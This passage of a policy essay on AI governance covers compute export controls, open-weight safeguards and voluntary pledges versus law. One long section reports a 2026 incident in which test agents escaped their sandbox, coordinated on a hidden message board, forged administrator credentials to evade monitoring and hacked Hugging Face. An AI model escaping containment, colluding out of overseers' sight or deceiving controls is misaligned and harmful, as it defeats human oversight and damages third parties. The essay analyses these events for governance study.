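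A second matrix in the study rates the same measures against four kinds of adversary at three levels of resources. When the adversary is the developer, 45 of the 60 ratings are "not applicable", because these measures take effect only after training. When the adversary is the model's operator, only 11 of the 60 are "adequate", and none is adequate against an operator with the resources of a state. A frontier developer usually operates its own models and knows them better than any inspector, so the ratings for well-resourced operators are probably the relevant ones.

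### Why safeguards on open-weight models bind least

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it has almost no control over the model's safeguards. Misuse filters on the developer's computers don't cover copies that people download and run on their own. Refusal training comes with the weights, but users can weaken it by retraining the model, even by accident when their purpose is harmless. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that one altered copy can spread to many other people.

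The developer also cannot see who is misusing the model or take it back, and a repair helps only the people who choose to install it. A cloud company cannot keep logs of a model that runs on somebody's own machine, and all ten levers that Ansari assigns to cloud platforms are ineffective there.

Open release lets anyone with suitable equipment examine the weights and test the developer's claims about the model, whereas a company that keeps its weights private can refuse such checks. Tse and colleagues also point out that the largest models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and modify, so mainly well-resourced groups could misuse them. This eases concern about amateurs somewhat, but does much less to ease concern about criminal organisations and hostile states.

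Filtering the training data looks like the most promising safeguard for these models, because users cannot simply remove a gap in a model's knowledge. So far the evidence comes from small models and one subject. Hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, so filtering it out would probably make a model worse at the work most people want it for.

The main safeguard left is the decision whether to release the weights at all. Tse and colleagues want developers to set stricter limits on dangerous capabilities before an open release than before a closed one, because no later safeguard can make up for a mistake. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, so a company with a commercial interest in open release has endorsed stricter limits. The framework is voluntary, however, and law also has to act before release.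 The EU's AI Office can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the market, but the order would not delete the copies that people had already downloaded.

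## Do controls on computing power constrain developers?

A government can act before a model's release by controlling the chips used to train it. Frontier models need tens of thousands of specialised chips, which customs officers can count and which, unlike model weights, cannot be copied. Their production depends on very few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. A government that can influence these companies has some influence over every developer that depends on them.

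"Compute controls" refers to several different tools. Export licences permit companies to ship chips abroad, so they affect who has computing power. Legal thresholds determine which developers have legal duties, based on how much computing power went into training a model, but they don't limit that amount. Hardware features, such as one that verifies a chip's approximate location, help officials detect smuggling.

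Licences work through the market, by making chips scarce for some buyers, and a compulsory location check works through technical design. But companies comply with both because a statute or regulation requires them to. If these controls succeed, they support Lessig's point that law can act indirectly, but provide little evidence about whether markets or technology could constrain developers without law.

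### How much is 10^26 operations?

An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used about 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about

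6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Training DeepSeek's V3 took a third of the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations and about 3% of California's 10^26, although V3 rivalled leading American models on many tests at the time. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but in practice developers get perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, 100,000 H100s would reach the EU's threshold in three days and California's in a month.

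Computing power is a convenient basis for a legal threshold because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, but can learn what the model can do only by testing it. However, the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued for two years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using an eighth of the computing, and so fall below California's threshold. The new model would be just as able to help somebody make a weapon, even though it would no longer be at the frontier.

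### Chinese access to chips since 2022

American controls on chip exports to China are the main test of whether a government can hold AI developers back by limiting their computing power. The United States has changed the controls often, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them.

| Date | What changed for Chinese buyers |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia sells China the A800 and H800, which exchange data more slowly |
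| October 2023 | The US restricts those versions too. Nvidia designs the weaker H20 |
| April 2025 | The US requires a licence for the H20, then relents that summer |
| January 2026 | Officials start to consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | The US restricts overseas data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies |

The first rule left a large gap. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Chinese companies could buy legally for about a year.

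According to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, the January 2026 change loosened controls under which officials had refused such licences by default. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) still capped a chip's shipments to China at half of that chip's shipments to American customers, and it required an independent laboratory to check every shipment and the buyer to screen remote users. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China, though it made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in its latest quarter.

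The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a median estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 were all H100s in one place, they could perform 10^26 operations in about three weeks. Smuggled chips are probably scattered among many owners, so this overstates what any one developer could do with them. The range is so wide that smuggling could be either a minor problem or a serious failure of the controls. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to a Senate committee that people are smuggling computers containing his company's chips into China.

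Chinese developers could also rent chips abroad. American rules required a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even for use elsewhere. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* dates this requirement to November 2023 and says officials confirmed in May 2026 that it still applied. But a Chinese company that pays a Malaysian data centre for time on its chips does not receive any chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a New York Times report of one such arrangement, in which the company Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre for Alibaba.

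### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The US House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 for a bill to restrict such rentals, as Introl notes, but the executive branch acted first, with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. In the rule's official text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says the restrictions will undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

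The US government has little direct authority over companies in China, so its rule on remote access to GPUs applies to the people who supply and run the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies to those companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, such as in Singapore, because the rule depends on where the ultimate parent company is based. If a data centre takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive, that change of use can also require a licence.

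"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H200 is rated at just under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 of them. At 40% of their top speed, 760 H200s would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations. A Chinese company could rent enough chips for a modest service without a licence, but far too few for a frontier training run. Spreading a run across several sites would not avoid the limit, because the rule counts linked data centres together.

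Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That is a strong threat to a business that needs a steady supply of new Nvidia chips, so much of the enforcement will come through the market. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment.

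### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI releases a major model about every six months. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects this interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing power. This is fairly good evidence that rented chips matter to Moonshot, though it is a prediction from unnamed people about a complete cut-off. Existing data centres still have two months to apply for licences, and some may get them.

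Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its planned November release of the GLM-5.5 model. One person familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule was a week old at the time, so it cannot have caused much of the delay up to then. The same person blamed the delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation.

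In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The stronger model's owner has already paid for the computing that made those answers good, so the imitator needs fewer chips. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that distillation could undercut the export controls for this reason. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore made their models harder to distil.

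These safeguards are one of the better examples of technical design restraining a developer without legal backing, because Z.AI cannot switch off a filter on Anthropic's computers. OpenAI and Anthropic use them because they lose business to imitators. The safeguards may have slowed Z.AI, but they give it no reason to make its models safer.

Chinese models have remained fairly close to American ones despite the controls. Epoch AI found in early 2026 that they had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Supporters of the controls can argue that the gap would have been smaller without them, while critics can argue that seven months is little to show for four years of effort. No one can settle the disagreement, because no one can observe what the gap would have been without the controls.

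A rough calculation suggests that Chinese developers have found ways to compensate. Suppose a developer has a tenth of its rival's computing power and equally good methods, and the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. The developer would need just over 26 months to match its rival's current model. The actual lag is much shorter, so Chinese developers must have had more than a tenth of the computing, better methods or help from distillation. Introl, which sells data-centre services, argues that the controls have widened the gap in computing power. That may well be true, but the resulting gap in models has so far been much smaller.

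Better methods are part of the explanation. In late November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let the model match ones with two to three trillion. A shortage of chips gives a company a strong reason to look for such savings, although American developers can copy many of them.

Domestic chips have helped less, at least until recently. In June 2025 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That would be a small supply for a whole country, though a substantial one for a single developer. Chinese factories could probably make many more if they had ASML's best machines, which is why the controls cover manufacturing equipment as well as chips.

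Chinese developers are probably under more pressure now than at any time since 2022. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes the American government and American AI companies simultaneously restricting tactics that Chinese developers had long relied on. If both continue, the size of the gap between American and Chinese developers in late 2027 will be better evidence of whether controls constrain developers than anything available today.

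### Chips that report where they are

Timing a chip's reply to a message can show roughly where the chip is. Suppose a computer in Singapore sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives two milliseconds after the number was sent, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 30 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but couldn't make it seem closer without extracting the key.

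Checking chips' locations would make smuggling harder to hide, but it wouldn't show who is using them. A chip in Malaysia could be used by a local hospital or, remotely, by a developer in Beijing, so officials would still need the remote-access rule and data centres that check their customers.

A bill called the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require such a mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, notes that the version a House committee passed in March would also accept "periodic" audits of the buyer's premises. She objects that a buyer who knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment first. She also thinks the department's deadline of up to a year is too long. Both objections seem right, though the department could require surprise audits and act before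 the deadline.

Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. No statute required this, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due before the Senate three days later, and congressional leaders were about to add the Chip Security Act to a bill that was very likely to pass. The year before, Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against a similar measure on chip exports, according to the senator who sponsored it.

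### The annual defence bill

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so legislators often attach measures to it that might not pass alone. This year's bill includes three measures on chips. House Republicans released its text on 8 December 2026, and the House could vote on it within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

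| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and require licences for remote access |
| Chip Security Act | Make companies track advanced chips that they ship abroad |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and require American permission to service restricted machines there |

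Negotiators softened the MATCH Act, which originally would have banned all servicing of those machines. Blackwell chips are one generation ahead of the H200, and current policy already keeps them from China. The bill would mainly make that policy harder to reverse, which matters because presidents have reversed several such policies. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system. Four months later, the next administration announced that it would not enforce it, and this November it rescinded most of the rule. A president could not cancel a statute this way, although the Blackwell ban would expire after a year and a half.

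### Whom do the controls restrain?

Export controls restrain Chinese developers but hardly affect how OpenAI or Anthropic tests a model or protects its weights. They may give American developers more computing power. A week after the remote-access rule took effect, The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 had fallen by 7% since the end of October, though other factors may have contributed.

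Export controls also don't reward good conduct. A Chinese company with excellent safeguards needs the same licence as a reckless one. Insurers' blanket exclusions for AI losses have the same weakness.

The AI Diffusion Rule came closer to restraining American developers. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer therefore could not have freely copied its best model to a data centre abroad. The November rule removed this control along with the rest.

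Supporters of export controls can reasonably argue that slowing Chinese developers makes it easier for American ones to be careful. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because less careful companies might take the lead, and that reason is weaker if some of those companies cannot get enough chips. The pauses of 2026 offer little evidence either way, since OpenAI's came before the remote-access rule and Anthropic gave other reasons for its delay.

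One objection is that an American developer's closest rivals are other American developers. Anthropic can fall behind OpenAI in a few weeks however many chips Moonshot has. The controls could also make the contest with China more hostile. Beijing denounced the measures in the defence bill when Congress took them up in July, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China threatened to retaliate against the November rule. A government that expects its rival to cut off its supplies has good reason to produce its own and to distrust proposals for a joint slowdown. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of the race, controls that doubled both the leader's advantage and the enmity between the teams would leave the leader exactly as careless as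 before.

Much therefore depends on whether American developers use their lead to be more careful, and the export rules don't require them to. The government could change this by attaching conditions to the advantages it gives them. For example, American companies are currently exempt from the licence requirement in Malaysia and the other four countries if exporters report their shipments. The exemption could also depend on an outside inspection of how well the company protects its model weights. This would serve the purpose of the controls, because a spy who copied a frontier model would get the benefit of 10^26 training operations without needing any chips to perform them.

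## What did the 2026 breach of Hugging Face show?

AI agents, as well as spies, can threaten a developer's security. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of its research systems and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, looking for the answers to a hacking test that OpenAI had set them. Around 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

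OpenAI already had a safety framework, automatic monitors and many paying customers, and California's SB 53 had been in force for six months. The breach is therefore a rare chance to compare what effect norms, markets, technical design and law each had on the same failure.

### Two months of warnings

Most of the dates below come from two documents that OpenAI published on 26 August, the summary *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

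| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file. More notes follow, and they become a message board |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a hacking test, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
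| 5 July | After an internal service crashes, OpenAI finds that agents had taken it over, and starts repairs |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it connects them with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
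| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report |

The agents escaped the closed test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a service it used to install software. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached five customer datasets, according to Hugging Face's statement in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

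Accounts differ on who discovered OpenAI's role. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had found the activity internally, but California's attorney general says that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The technical report largely reconciles the two accounts. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned agents attacking its own systems, and OpenAI tied them to Hugging Face the next day, when the two companies compared stolen credentials. KQED notes that Hugging Face had by then shut down the intrusion on its own.

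### Safeguards that were not running

The repairs of early July lasted one day once the tests resumed. Containment clearly failed, but OpenAI also had safeguards that it wasn't using. Its automatic monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out, covered much of its training and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these hacking tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The estimate probably overstates the monitors' performance a little, because OpenAI has since improved them using what it learned from the breach.

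OpenAI had deliberately switched off other protections to measure how well the models could hack. That is a reasonable goal, and a model that refused the task would have spoiled the measurement. Monitoring the models' reasoning without intervening would not have spoiled it, so the purpose of the test doesn't explain why nobody was doing so.

The alert of 27 June is more troubling, because the technology worked. Responders found the message board and saw that agents were using it to move through the network, but staff let the test continue. On 5 July, the leaders handling the crash did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although one team had seen signs of it in May and the June responders had found it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can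 show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It has also added the containment measures described earlier.

The models' training restrained some of them. Several agents declined to join the attack, and one called it "clearly unethical", but hundreds went ahead. The test encouraged persistence. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

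### What OpenAI disclosed without being forced to

OpenAI went public on 21 July, one day after linking its agents to the Hugging Face breach, and no American AI statute required it to. But it would have struggled to stay silent for long, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server in their evidence. The announcement is therefore weak evidence that a company would reveal an escape that no outsider had noticed. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, called the announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

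Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding details about the breach, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged questions about it the day before. The next day, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

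OpenAI had promised from the start to share more, so this pressure may have affected the amount of detail more than the decision to publish. The disclosure was fairly impressive. OpenAI revealed the advice of 27 June, which it could have left out and which Axios made the centre of its story, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own report on the models' behaviour the same day. Anthropic and Meta made their similar disclosures within weeks of OpenAI's announcement, which suggests that a norm of admitting such incidents was forming.

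A company that writes its own incident report decides how far up the hierarchy to look. OpenAI's August account of the missed signals is mostly about technical teams and the leaders who responded to incidents. The New York Times report of 29 September about dismissed staff warnings concerns the people with the power to slow the work down. The two accounts are compatible, since executives can ignore general warnings without knowing about a particular message board.

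### A lawsuit, but no visible loss of customers

Customers had little reason of their own to punish OpenAI. It says the breach affected no customer data or products, and there is no sign in the third-quarter figures discussed earlier that many businesses left. It is also hard to find an investor who publicly withdrew. OpenAI's main visible setback came from its own choice to shut down the models involved and delay its largest training run.

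A court could still impose consequences on OpenAI. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued the company in San Francisco. The suit's central claim is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It asks the court to prevent a repeat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

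Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out the lawsuit's legal theory, which combines two California laws. One is a computer crime statute that forbids anyone to access a system, or cause someone else to access it, "knowingly and without permission". The other, in effect since 1 January 2026, bars a company that developed or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

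The second law prevents OpenAI from blaming its agents, but it doesn't obviously establish that OpenAI acted knowingly. Hutchins makes this point about hacking law in general, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST responds that OpenAI knew its agents were running out of control. The alert of 27 June supports that argument, although knowing that agents are misusing an internal network doesn't amount to knowing that they will attack another company.

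The public knows about the June alert because OpenAI disclosed it. The next developer's lawyers may well advise it to say less, because plaintiffs could use what it discloses. Liability could therefore weaken the norm of candour, even as it gives companies a reason to be careful. A legislature could reduce this conflict by limiting how plaintiffs may use such disclosures, or by making them compulsory so that a company would gain nothing by keeping quiet.

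### Why California's reporting rule did not apply

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Jonathan Snow told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Snow works for the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. The statute lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" (text reproduced by CounselStack).

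| SB 53's definition | Did the breach fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, "that results in death or bodily injury" | No, because there are no reports of injuries |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | No, because the reported damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Only in part: OpenAI lost control, but without any reported injury |
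| A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguably |

The fourth kind, which Goodwin (2025) summarises, requires no injury. The agents forged administrator credentials to get past OpenAI's controls, which looks like deception. Behaviour that a test was designed to provoke is exempt, but this might not have helped OpenAI, because it had designed the test to provoke hacking of a practice target, not of OpenAI itself. A prosecutor could therefore have argued that OpenAI had to report the incident, though the phrase "materially greater catastrophic risk" is vague enough that OpenAI would have had a good reply.

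If SB 53 had applied, it would have required less of OpenAI than the company did voluntarily. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. The law would have given it 15 days from 20 July, until 4 August, to file a report, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page indicates that such reports are confidential.

A broader duty to report any escape from a test environment, whether or not it hurt anyone, would have mattered more in the spring. If the deadline had run from the sighting in late May, a report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. If it had run from the June alert, the report would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already inside. New York's 72-hour deadline would have moved the second date up to 30 June, but New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so their laws wouldn't have covered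 the breach either. A report alone wouldn't have stopped the tests, since the Office of Emergency Services cannot order a developer to halt them, but it might have made somebody senior at OpenAI read the evidence. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law.

Europe had a different gap. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents already applied, but the Commission could not yet enforce it. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from "a company blog post". It is also unclear how far the Act covered the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI never planned to release it. The second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale, but OpenAI had removed protections from the commercial version for the test.

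### Questions that only governments could insist on

Delangue and the AI executives could ask OpenAI for details, but OpenAI was free to ignore them. A subpoena is harder to ignore because it is an order to hand over evidence. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI one in the week of the August report, and a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed with a subpoena on 30 September.

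In California's investigation, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's summary of the state's court filing. The undisclosed incidents may have been minor, and OpenAI said in July that it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face breach, but outsiders cannot check that without a list of the incidents.

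Legal demands have not yet produced the list either. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesman said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major lab had identified.

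Bonta sued on 16 November under two laws not written for AI. One allows the state to stop a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares. The other, the Unfair Competition Law, bans misleading business practices, and Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it tested its models securely and monitored them closely. OpenAI may therefore be penalized under an older law for a voluntary assurance that it could have broken without penalty under SB 53. This supports the view that general law can cope with new technology, though Bonta took four months to sue and no court has yet accepted his argument.

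The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and Bonta has named two, OpenAI's company and its linked foundation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted each of a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he is seeking an injunction as well. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could affect its conduct more than a small fine would.

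The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where these affected the EU, and what they changed afterwards. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Campaigners want the Commission to check for itself what companies tell it and, if necessary, fine them or remove their models from the market.

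### Could an adequate law have prevented it?

Before July, OpenAI had strong reasons to contain its agents. It had a published safety framework, a reputation to protect and staff who worried about losing control of AI. None of this led anyone to stop the test on 27 June. That counts against the idea that norms can replace law only if a good law would have done better.

A rule requiring developers to monitor every test of a model with advanced hacking skills would probably have helped, judging by OpenAI's estimate of what its monitors would have caught. A legislator in 2025 might not have thought of such a rule. But even without foreseeing the attack, an inspector with access to the company could have asked why OpenAI monitored its coding agents more closely than agents it had told to hack, and who had the authority to stop a test. The breach is therefore fairly good evidence against relying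 on norms and voluntary safeguards alone, but much weaker evidence that California's present law is a remedy.

A single incident cannot show how often voluntary safeguards succeed, because successful containment does not make the news. It also cannot show how much of OpenAI's candour came from honesty and how much from the prospect of investigation. When OpenAI went public on 21 July, the Commission was twelve days from gaining its powers, and state prosecutors could already investigate misleading claims.

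The technical report recounts the advice of 27 June but gives no reason for it. The lawsuits may reveal more than OpenAI has. If either case reaches discovery, the plaintiffs could ask for the messages that staff sent that day.

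## Do voluntary measures delay law or prepare for it?

Voluntary promises can prepare for law, as they did when California's SB 53 turned earlier promises into legal duties. At the federal level, though, companies' promises may have taken the place of a law. Members of Congress introduced a bill on frontier AI in July 2026, the same week that OpenAI admitted its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House accord, and a Republican senator blocked a stricter bill the same day.

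### How a promise can head off a statute

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how voluntary measures can delay law. In the model, people who want a law must pay to organise and campaign for it. Companies can act first by doing some of what the law would require, and they do just enough that the public no longer finds a campaign for the rest worth its cost. Giving opponents part of what they want keeps them out of politics, much as a company keeps rivals out of its market by making entry unprofitable.

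Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public, and a campaign for it would cost 20 and have a 50% chance of success. If companies do nothing, the campaign has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30, so it goes ahead. If companies voluntarily provide 60 of the 100, the law would add only 40, and the campaign's expected value falls to 0.5 × 40 − 20 = 0. Companies can therefore avoid the law by voluntarily providing 60% of its benefit.

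The public gains from this, since it gets 60 for certain instead of a gamble worth 30. Maxwell and colleagues likewise find conditions under which self-regulation leaves everyone better off, counting the money saved on politics. But the public gains only if it judges the pledge correctly. If a pledge appears to be worth 60 and delivers only 20, nobody campaigns, and the public is worse off than if the companies had promised nothing. That is a serious risk with frontier AI, because outsiders can rarely check a developer's precautions and the developer can later withdraw its promise.

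Maxwell and colleagues' evidence comes from toxic chemicals. They measured the threat of regulation by growth in the membership of conservation groups, and found that companies cut their releases more when the threat rose. This supports the first half of the argument, that companies improve when they fear a law, although conservationists may also have pressured companies directly. It doesn't show that the improvement then prevented a law.

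*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by the economists Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad, models how self-regulation affects the timing of public regulation. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays, because a government that thinks a company may act by itself has a reason to wait. Activists gain when there is no active regulator and companies regulate themselves to prevent or end boycotts, but they lose when companies do it to pre-empt an active regulator. American developers made their 2023 promises when Congress was a long way from legislating, but they signed the September accord after months of negotiation over federal bills. The accord therefore fits the pre-emption case better than the 2023 promises do.

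### Who finds a pledge reassuring?

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on how three groups that demand environmental rules (voters, activists and government officials) responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much tougher government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined.

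The results for officials matter most here, because one might expect regulators to see through a modest pledge. The finding about unanimity also suggests why rivals might sign the same document. Neither Microsoft, Amazon nor any Chinese developer signed the September accord, but a voter who saw OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI on the list could easily have thought the whole industry had signed.

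In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) found in two studies that a company's announcement of a voluntary measure, such as selling only cage-free eggs, can increase support for legislation rather than reduce it, though the effect varied with people's politics. People may conclude from the announcement that the problem is under control, or they may notice for the first time that it deserves a law.

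These findings can be reconciled because the studies asked about different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the practice the company had just adopted, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules much stricter than the companies' programmes. A pledge could well increase public support for writing it into law while reducing support for stricter rules. If the same is true of AI, voluntary safety frameworks should make it easier to pass laws that require frameworks, but harder to pass laws that set minimum standards or let officials block a release. However, environmental surveys are only suggestive evidence about AI, and a federal bill can depend on a few senators whose reasons have little to do with how the average voter reacts to a pledge.

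### Did the accord block the Safety Board bill?

On 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the board would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to give it access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

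Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill without a vote unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, so we can't tell from the bill's failure how many senators supported it. Cruz argued that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also said that federal standards had to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and that Congress should not legislate hastily. Roll Call does not report that he cited the companies' existing promises as a reason for objecting.

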